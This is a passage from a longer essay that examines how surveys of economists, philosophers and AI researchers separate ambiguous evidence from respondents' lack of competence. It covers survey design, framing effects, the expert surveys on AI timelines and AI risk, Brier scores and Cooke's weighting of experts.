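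The main published figures are weighted by confidence. If five economists vote "uncertain" with a confidence of 4 and five vote "agree" with a confidence of 8, half of them are uncertain, but the weighted share who are uncertain is 20 out of 60, or 33%. Real votes have a similar gap in confidence. pstblog (2016) analyzed the panel's data and found an average confidence of 4.3 for "uncertain", compared with 8.2 for "strongly agree" and 7.8 for "strongly disagree".

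A low confidence score beside "uncertain" might mean that the economist knows little about the subject or can't decide which way the evidence points. A high score is easier to interpret. The Clark Center Forum's *Richard Thaler*, a page of the economist's votes, lists him as "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 about whether closing the US Department of Education would have no measurable effect on the average school student. He was presumably sure that the question had no clear answer. The average of 4.3 suggests that few of his colleagues use the scale this way.

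Thaler also voted "no opinion" on whether trade wars would slow global growth, and commented that he didn't know what he was supposed to assume. He was objecting to the question, but the vote alone would look the same if he had lacked the knowledge to answer.

### What makes economists uncertain

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, classified the panel's first 80 questions by how much research existed on each. On average, about a quarter of votes were "uncertain" or "no opinion". That share was about 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large literature than on comparable questions with none, and the share of votes against the majority view was 8 points lower. If "uncertain" measured only how well informed each economist was, its use should have depended less on the topic. The result is good evidence that "uncertain" reflects the state of the research, although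 Gordon and Dahl relied on their own judgement in deciding what counted as a large literature.

Gordon and Dahl combined "uncertain" with "no opinion" because both were associated with the same features of economists and questions. This is a warning for anyone copying the panel's format. If economists followed the definitions, specialists should have chosen "no opinion" much less often than others, while a large literature should have mainly reduced "uncertain" votes. Perhaps panel members don't use the two answers as intended, or there were too few "no opinion" votes to reveal a difference. Failure to vote was unrelated to the question, so they attributed it to busy schedules.

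Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, studied 8,425 votes cast up to 2018. They found that economists were more confident on questions where the panel agreed, and about 0.9 points more confident on questions in their own field. They left out "no opinion" because it has no confidence score, so neither analysis uses the distinction between ambiguous evidence and lack of competence.

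They also looked for an effect of ideology. They analysed statistically who agreed with whom and found that the main divide was between economists who favour free markets and those who favour government intervention. The questions most closely tied to this divide included those on raising the minimum wage and bailing out car makers. On the most divisive fifth of questions, the most ideological fifth of economists were on average 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth. This difference was larger than the one associated with expertise, and it appeared on both sides of the divide.

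On the most divisive question, the estimated chance of an "uncertain" vote was under 5% for the most ideological economist and about 20% for the least. Part of this gap may come from the method, because economists who rarely choose the middle answer are likely to score as more ideological. Kozlowski and Van Gunten could not adjust for this in their analysis of "uncertain" votes, but they did in their analysis of confidence, where the finding held. A confident answer may therefore come from someone who has looked at only one side of a question, so a low rate of "uncertain" answers doesn't show that a group is competent.

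### Economists on AI and growth

The Clark Center Forum's *AI and Growth* reports a poll from late 2025 on whether adopting AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. The poll's percentages are weighted by confidence.

| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
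| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

"Uncertain" was the most common answer on both panels. Its unweighted shares were probably even higher, since economists who vote "uncertain" usually report low confidence. The weighting also removes anyone who chose "no opinion", so the table doesn't show how many economists felt unqualified to judge.

The comments are more helpful. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley described ways in which AI could raise productivity and ways in which it could lower it, for instance by reducing education, and called its future "even more uncertain than the future usually is". Someone who can explain how the question might go either way probably has a reason to be uncertain. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute also thought the uncertainty was unusually large, but agreed with the statement because he thought there was a more than 50% chance that productivity growth would rise by at least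 half a percentage point. Another economist with the same estimate could reasonably have voted "uncertain", because the format doesn't specify how probable a claim must be before someone should agree with it.

The word "substantial" leaves more room for interpretation. Since September 2022, the Clark Center Forum has used it for an effect large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". Two economists who forecast the same effect could disagree about whether it meets that standard.

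### Comparisons with the public

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compares the panel's answers to 19 questions with those of about 1,000 American households. It merges the panel's answers even further by counting "uncertain" and "no opinion" together as uncertainty. On one statement about large banks, 77% of the economists fell into this category. This figure doesn't show whether the question needs more research or the panel needs more specialists in banking.

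Sapienza and Zingales found that economists and the public differed most on the questions where economists agreed most with each other. One explanation they considered is that experts guess much as everyone else does when a question has no right answer. A separate count of the economists who felt unqualified would have tested this explanation more fairly.

The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* repeated the comparison with ten later statements and a sample of 100 people recruited online. It also counted economists who didn't respond as having no opinion. By this measure, 61% of economists and 46% of the public had an opinion on the average statement. On the statement about AI and growth, the figures were 46% and 43%, so the economists look hardly more able to judge it than the public.

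This is hard to believe because, among respondents who took a side on AI, 96% of economists agreed with the statement, compared with 51% of the public. Guessing would produce a nearly even split like the public's, though real disagreement would too. The economists who withheld an opinion had probably also thought about the question more than the public had, but the merged category can't show that.

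The survey also asked members of the public to rate their own knowledge of economics. Those who rated it at least seven out of ten gave opinions slightly more often than the rest, but their views were no closer to the economists'.

### Philosophers on machine consciousness

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, offered more answers in its 2020 survey of professional philosophers than either of the other panels did. Respondents could accept a position, lean towards it, or choose another answer such as "agnostic/undecided", "insufficiently familiar with the issue", "the question is too unclear to answer" or "there is no fact of the matter".

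| Reason for not taking a side | Climate study | Chicago panel | Philosophers' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence or arguments are inconclusive | A wide range, or "not appropriate" | "Uncertain" | "Agnostic/undecided" |
| The respondent doesn't know the subject | Leave the event out | "No opinion" | "Insufficiently familiar" |
| The question is unclear | No separate answer | No separate answer | "Too unclear to answer" |
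| The respondent has no time | Leave the event out | No vote | "Skip" |

Philosophers used these options freely. For each question, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* counts the respondents who skipped it or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. Of 1,785 respondents, only 15 did so on the existence of God, but 714 (40%) did so on Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about whether to take one box or two when someone has already predicted your choice. So specialists will admit that they don't know enough to answer a question in their own discipline, at least when the form makes this easy and they answer anonymously.

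The respondents who remained still differed in competence. Of everyone who considered themselves familiar enough with Newcomb's problem to answer, 39% would take two boxes and 31% would take one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% would take two and 21% would take one. Specialists may share a mistake, so this doesn't prove them right. But it does show that asking about familiarity is a fairly weak test of competence, and that people who pass it can answer very differently from specialists.

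The survey also asked which groups include some conscious members. For AI systems as they were in 2020, 3% accepted or leaned towards consciousness, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. For future AI systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against.

That leaves about a third who took neither side on future systems. The headline results don't separate those who were undecided from those who thought the question unclear. Either response would make sense, since theories of consciousness conflict and "future" could mean ten years from now or ten thousand. For systems of the time, only about 14% took neither side, although the same philosophers were relying on the same theories. Familiarity wouldn't explain the difference, because the option to declare oneself unfamiliar covered the whole question. Only 72 of 1,164 people used it or skipped the question. A philosopher who knew a great deal about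 animal minds but nothing about AI would have had no reason to opt out.

PhilPapers also discards some of this detail in its analysis of how opinions changed between 2009 and 2020. It scores accepting a position as 100, leaning towards it as 75 and rejecting it as 0. Respondents who are agnostic, find the question too unclear or believe there is no fact of the matter all score 50. This makes it possible to average the answers, but the scores no longer show why a respondent didn't take a side.

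### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they see how the tests and calculations can go wrong. People who are committed to the technology but rely on others' results are more certain, and people who are alienated from it or committed to a rival are the least certain. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty at a middle distance from the technology the "certainty trough". His claim complicates the use of confidence as a sign of competence.

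The economists' votes seem to contradict the first part of this. Gordon and Dahl found that economists were about 0.7 points more confident on questions in their own field and, in the most thorough analysis, 3 percentage points less likely to vote "uncertain". Kozlowski and Van Gunten found a similar rise in confidence but no significant difference in "uncertain" votes.

The climate scientists' answers are weak evidence for the opposite. Core experts gave very wide ranges in 38% of cases, compared with a third for the whole group. The whole group includes the core experts, so the share among the others must have been below a third. But only 43 people gave ranges, most of them several times, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

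One possible explanation is that specialists know better than others how good the evidence is. They know the answer to a question with a large literature and have reason to be confident, but they also know how much is missing on a question like the fate of West Antarctica. Gordon and Dahl could test this with their existing data by comparing specialists and non-specialists on the questions with little or no research behind them. If the explanation is right, specialists should vote "uncertain" more often than non-specialists on those questions, even though they do so less often overall.

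Neither panel tests MacKenzie's claim well, however, because the category of "specialist" is too broad. Both analyses of the economists count anyone whose main field matches the topic, so a labour economist is a specialist on every question about wages, even if they have never studied the particular policy. MacKenzie might have placed many of these people in the middle of his graph, among those who trust results that others produced.

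The findings on ideology fit his account better. He thought the most certain people were those who were committed to a technology but did not do the research themselves. Kozlowski and Van Gunten found that economists committed to one side of a long-running argument were unusually confident about exactly the questions in dispute. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a survey on AI risk by recording how close respondents are to the relevant research and, separately, how committed they are to speeding up or slowing down AI development.

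## Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers gives respondents fewer ways to decline a question than the climate study, the Chicago panel or the philosophers' survey did, but its last page asks how much thought they have given to the subject. Its data therefore give some idea of how informative a headline figure is when many respondents had no settled opinion.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

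Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, though the 2024 results do not appear to be public. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. They offered each respondent $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that researchers who worry about AI would have no special reason to take part.

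All respondents gave probabilities for the long-run effects of advanced AI, but the other questions were assigned at random. Some forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others forecast when machines would do so in every occupation. Each respondent estimated when AI would reach four of 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and answered one of three versions of the question about human extinction.

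Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

### No box for "don't know"

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the first version of the questionnaire, which has no "don't know" answer for any opinion question. Its introduction says that many of the questions involve substantial uncertainties and asks people to "just give us your current best guesses". Tomas and Lena both have to guess, though for different reasons.

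According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 questions were nearly identical. Grace and colleagues list the kinds of answers they discarded that year, and "don't know" is not among them. Two sets of questions did offer "I don't understand" as an answer. At most 22 of about 1,350 people chose it for any of the 11 worrying scenarios, and at most 18 of about 660 chose it for any of the 11 traits that future AI systems might have. Respondents could choose that answer if they found the wording unclear, but those who understood the question and had no basis for a view could not honestly choose it.

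Respondents could skip every question except one, which asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The form would not continue without an answer, so anyone who reached that page faced the same difficulty as Tomas.

On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts cites this figure against the suspicion that unconcerned researchers dropped out partway, leaving a more worried sample. If the 5% who left early and the 5% who skipped the later extinction question were all the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median.

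This is a convincing reply to the charge of bias. But a response rate of 96% also means that people with no opinion answered, much as members of the public did in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment when they had no "don't know" box. The few blanks don't identify people who lacked knowledge either. Respondents most often skipped the question about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, the job in the survey they know best, and 10% left it blank. In the 2016 version, that question was the last row of a grid of four occupations, so some respondents may just have been tired.

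After most groups of questions, the 2016 questionnaire showed about one respondent in ten an optional box asking which considerations had been important in their answers. Respondents could use it to list arguments on both sides or to explain why they thought no number was justified. These replies could help tell ambiguous evidence from lack of competence, but the published results consist almost entirely of numbers.

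### The same question in two forms

For questions about dates, a random half of the respondents said in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for machines that outperform humans at every task. Someone with a definite view could answer either version from the same probability curve. But the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

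The numbers printed in the question may explain part of this gap. Someone without a settled view who is asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years might write 10%, 30% and 50%, which puts a 50% chance 40 years away. The same person, asked how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, might write 5, 15 and 30 years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet the date by which respondents gave an even chance of this happening was about 70 years later for occupations than for tasks, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

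| What respondents estimated | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to an even chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 17 years (question asks for years) | 34 years (question asks for probabilities) |
| Year with an even chance that machines outperform humans | 2047 (at every task) | 2116 (at every occupation) |
| Average chance that AI causes extinction or similar | 16.2% (through any AI advances) | 19.4% (through loss of control over AI) |

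Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the second row. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast the automation of occupations had also just estimated when four particular jobs would be automated and named one they expected to be among the last. Thinking of a difficult job may well lead people to give a later date, but a forecaster who had worked through the question beforehand would already have thought of difficult jobs.

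The medians in the third row are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Chance could account for some of the difference, since 51% of the group asked about loss of control gave at least 10%, as did 47% of the other group. But the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Perhaps mentioning loss of control brings a specific scenario to mind, and people find a specific scenario easier to believe than a general statement. If so, the wording would have had less effect on respondents who had already considered the possible causes.

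Framing effects alone can't distinguish Tomas from Lena, and neither can asking twice, because both may accept whichever date the form suggests. Comparing groups within the sample would tell more. The survey also asks how much thought people have given to when such machines will arrive, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal". If the gap between 17 and 34 years disappeared among people who had thought about timing but remained among the rest, that would point to non-attitudes. If it remained in both groups, either the evidence is ambiguous or thinking about the question does not make people competent to answer it. The anonymised answers are public, and *reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai* announces a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski with open-source code.

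Some answers were wrong regardless of the evidence. About 200 of the 2,752 people who forecast when events would happen gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, as if an achievement were less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. Some had apparently read the three probabilities as shares that had to add up to 100%. Like Gouret's check on investors, this test detects only people who contradict themselves. Grace and colleagues removed the contradictory answers, but careless guesses that happened to rise over time stayed in the data.

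The surveys are more reliable about changes in forecasts than about the dates themselves. Both versions of the 2023 question gave an even chance sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. If the wording pushes answers in the same direction each year, it distorts the dates much more than the change between surveys.

### People who had barely thought about it

The question on prior thought offers five answers, from "very little" to "a great deal". The example beside "a lot" is "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". The question is close to a don't-know filter, but it comes after the questions it would have filtered.

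About four respondents in ten (1,113) chose "a lot" or "a great deal". If the examples given with the answers are taken literally, the majority had not thought enough to have their own views, yet nearly all of them gave a probability of extinction. The examples are only illustrations, and people who chose "a moderate amount" ("I read something about it now and again") may well have formed an opinion. It is harder to say that of the 621 who chose "a little" or "very little", for whom the topic had at most come up in conversation a few times.

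Respondents who had thought little about the risk gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal about it gave a median of 9%.

AI Impacts makes a strong case against the complaint that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey and so inflated its results. The median was still 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the topic, and such people are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. Grace and colleagues also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common, but the team found no sign that such differences had much effect on the results.

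The same figure also suggests that the answer depends little on knowledge of the topic, since people who can't remember thinking about the question give the same typical answer as everyone else. Perhaps 5% is what a numerate person writes for something that sounds serious but unlikely. Other signs of experience also make little difference. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56.3% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

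Equal medians are weak evidence of equal beliefs, though, because people prefer round numbers and a median tends to jump from one to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. In a 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, and the median for the worst outcome was lower, at 2%.

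A table in the appendix to the 2023 results must contain an error. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little, but another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. The 71% and 34% would also account for about 1,000 people, almost everyone in the sample who gave 10% or more, leaving fewer than 30 among the nearly 1,000 respondents who had thought about it moderately. If the 71% was swapped with the 41% in the row above, on extremely good outcomes, the shares become 34% for little thought, about 37% for moderate thought and 41% for a lot. These shares fit the other figures and would mean that thought makes a small difference.

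Ambiguous evidence could produce the same pattern. If the arguments on extinction are inconclusive, people who study them will not converge on a new answer, and their median estimate may stay close to that of people who haven't studied them. On Newcomb's problem, by contrast, specialists were almost twice as likely as philosophers in general to prefer two boxes. The survey can't distinguish an inconclusive literature from one that respondents haven't read, because it asks how much they have thought about the issue but not what they concluded or why.

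### Researchers as forecasters

Some social scientists object to asking AI researchers for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise Grace's survey for treating respondents as if they had privileged access to relevant knowledge. In their view, demanding probabilities hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind Grace's survey focuses on existential risk. Karanam, a member of the University College London (UCL) team behind their own survey, writes that the value of researchers' views lay in showing how the people closest to the technology see its risks, "not in their predictive power".

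Grace concedes much of this. She says experts' predictions differ so widely that each expert must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the average of their answers might still be good. One of her reasons for surveying them anyway is that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk. That would reassure the public if it were true, but her results show it is false. She told Scientific American that collecting this information should not crowd out everything else, but that it deserved "at least one survey".

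On this defence, researchers' concern is news even if they are wrong, but a 5% that someone improvises in a few seconds is poor evidence of concern. Grace's point is therefore better supported by the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject, whose median was 9%, than by the headline figure. Some of them will have thought about it because they were already worried, but that doesn't matter if the aim is only to show that many researchers are worried.

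The two teams also disagree about each other's methods. The UCL team invited 99,516 people. Grace gives the survey's response rate as 4%, which counts the 4,260 people in the final analysis, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Grace's own response rate of 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and is about twice the UCL survey's 7.6%. The UCL team offered no payment.

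### What worries researchers most

In a survey in June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk was 3.4%. The team concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

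This result is compatible with a 5% median for extinction or a similar outcome, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. Grace's respondents had similar concerns. When they rated 11 scenarios, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the number of people who found it extremely concerning.

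The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. There were separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Many of the people in those categories were probably not thinking of extinction, and some answers may fall into more than one category. Still, the five categories, including the 3.4%, add up to 12%, so the share of researchers whose main worry is losing control of AI, in some sense, could be a few times larger than 3.4%.

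An advantage of asking an open question about worries is that Lena can answer it without making a forecast, and she is the best authority on what worries her. About 13% of the final sample left the box blank, a far higher share than skipped the average question in Grace's survey. But someone who has never considered extinction and someone who has studied the arguments about it and rejected them may both write "misinformation". The answer doesn't show which of them is competent to judge the risk, or what either thinks of the evidence.

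O'Donovan and colleagues did include a forecast. They asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, deliberately leaving the term undefined. Of their respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose "neither". Some who chose "neither" may have balanced views and others no view, as with the British respondents who chose the midpoint. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

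They also conclude that uncertainty is greatest among the researchers closest to the technology, which resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough. Their results show that researchers have many different worries, but each researcher could be quite sure of their own. One figure suggests that researchers are less uncertain than the public. When the team asked whether companies should be free to train AI on publicly available text and images, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. But people may find it easier to hold a firm opinion on what companies should be allowed to do than on the chance of a catastrophe.

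Other surveys have asked about things closer to what researchers know from their work. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. An engineer who trains such systems has some direct evidence on that question. The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 people it called AI experts how positive they felt about AI's effects and who should govern it. They were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

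### High risk and high benefit

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers about AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report the share of people in each group.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
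| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambiguous" here refers to a pattern of attitudes, not to whether the evidence determines a probability. Ambivalence also differs from ambiguity of evidence, because a scientist can be sure both that AI will cure diseases and that criminals will use it.

The profiles matter for survey design because a single scale would hide them. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about the balance of risks and benefits and found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. A person who expects enormous good and enormous harm could answer "balanced", and so could one who expects little of either. When asked about benefits and risks separately, many of the scientists expected a lot of both and almost none expected little of either. Grace's five boxes have a similar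 advantage, since 64% of her respondents put some probability on both the best and the worst outcome.

### What familiarity shows

Grace asked people how much they had thought about AI's effects, whereas Field asked how familiar they were with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. Field sent about 1,090 invitations and received 111 responses.

| Safety term | Never heard of it, or only the name | Know it well or fairly well |
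|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 8% |

Field's table shows that 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. The abstract therefore understates awareness when it reports that only 21% had heard of it.

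Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge outside safety. More than 40% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, two standard topics in machine-learning courses. People who work in a field don't know all of its vocabulary, so a low score on one specialised term is a weaker sign of incompetence than it looks.

Field found that people who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

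If the inference is right, low probabilities of catastrophe come disproportionately from people in Lena's position, and anyone combining expert estimates could reasonably give the low ones less weight. If it is wrong, doing so would discount competent sceptics and make the panel look more worried than the field is.

The sample makes the inference hard to support. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. People who join such a programme probably already care about AI risk, and they learn its vocabulary there. Their concern and familiarity could therefore be correlated without either causing the other.

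There were also probably only seven safety researchers, since every average that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, for example, was 1.57 out of 5, or 11/7, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If all seven knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and familiarity had no connection with concern among everyone else, a rough calculation from the published figures still gives a correlation of about −0.15 to −0.2 for the whole sample. Seven people could thus account for most of the −0.23. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

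The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a critic could use Field's reasoning to argue that worry about AI comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work. Neither this argument nor Field's is strong on these data, but they have the same form, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other. Judging AI risk may require both kinds of knowledge, in which case few of the respondents were fully competent to do it.

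Field ran an experiment to test more directly what causes scepticism. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If sceptics only lacked the arguments, reading them should have raised concern. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance.

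Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading also teaches people much less than studying the literature would. Field suggests that people resisted the passages because they held coherent and distinct worldviews, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were sceptical because they lacked information.

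Field's ratings probably also miss some people who had the idea of instrumental convergence but didn't know the term. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to that idea, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. So at least 14% of the sample accepted something like the idea without knowing more than its name. Some may have worked it out for themselves, and others may have agreed because the statement sounded plausible.

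Agreement that the risks are "overstated" is an equally uncertain guide to what people believe about them. In the same survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they think the danger is real but have heard people put its probability at 99%. Counting such a person as a sceptic would be a mistake, but a survey that records only the level of agreement doesn't distinguish them from someone who sees no danger at all.

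Respondents' comments on the passages show more about their competence than their ratings do. One objected that the author had extended a trend line without asking whether the trend might level off, and compared this with using Moore's law to predict impossibly small transistors. This respondent had understood an argument and found a specific fault in it, whether or not the fault is decisive. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". This respondent might have done the same or might have skimmed the page. A follow-up question asking what evidence would have persuaded them could have settled which.

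## What scored forecasts show about expertise

A respondent who finds a specific fault in an argument has understood it, but may still be a poor judge of how likely things are. Researchers can check this by asking for probabilities on questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn.

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose Ruth and Lena forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Lena writes 50% every time, so she scores 0.25 on every question. Ruth gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. She scores 0.04 on the eight events she leaned the right way on and 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16.

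Suppose Lena and Ruth forecast the same ten events. Lena gives every event a 50% chance, while Ruth gives each one either 20% or 80%. Both are perfectly calibrated if the events they called 20%, 50% or 80% likely happened that often. Ruth still gets a better Brier score (0.16 against Lena's 0.25, where lower is better) because she could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, so calibration alone is weak evidence of competence. Lena's score would not count against her if nobody did better, since the events might have been as unpredictable as coin tosses. Ruth's score suggests that there was evidence to use, unless she was lucky. Someone guessing at random would lean the right way on at least eight of ten events about 5% of the time, so researchers need many more than ten questions to tell skill from luck.

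Some people consistently forecast well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament "superforecasters". A US intelligence research agency sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. The superforecasters' score was a quarter lower, and this would be true on either of the two scales researchers use for Brier scores. One scale doubles every score, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

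### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights the members of an expert panel by their answers to test questions. These "seed questions" come from the experts' own field, and the researchers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

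On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. To measure how far an expert departs from this pattern, researchers calculate 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, pᵢ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and sᵢ are the actual shares. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large, according to the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

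The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. The expert's three values divide a scale of plausible answers into four parts. If pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to each part and rᵢ is that part's share of the scale, the information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads their probability evenly over the whole scale.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. Researchers often set the cutoff at 0.05, or wherever the combined forecast performs best. The three experts in this table are invented, and their ranges all centre on 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

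| Where the 20 true answers fell | Calibration | Usual range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 20 to 80 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.0002 | 0% |

Calibration varies far more than information, so an expert who is often wrong gets little weight even if their ranges are narrow. An expert whose ranges cover almost the whole scale for every seed question also gets very little weight.

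Seed questions are therefore a promising way to tell Tomas from Lena. If he gives narrow, accurate ranges on them but 0 to 100% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, his wide range probably reflects the evidence on catastrophe. If she gives huge ranges on everything, they probably reflect her own lack of knowledge. This works only if the seed questions require the same knowledge as the main question. Questions about past AI test results would show whether someone follows the field, but not whether they can judge how governments would react to a dangerous system.

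Cooke's weights seem to improve modestly on a simple average. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), compared the two in 33 studies. On the seed questions used to set the weights, the weighted combination did better in all but one study. That test is too easy, so they also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and compared the two on the rest. The weighted combination then did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Its ranges were about twice as informative as those of the simple average, but somewhat less well calibrated.

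The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier tested the weighted combination in 14 studies by leaving out one seed question at a time. It came out ahead in only nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased. Leaving out a question shifts weight towards the experts who did worst on it, and the test then scores the combination on that same question.

### Credentials, specialism and confidence

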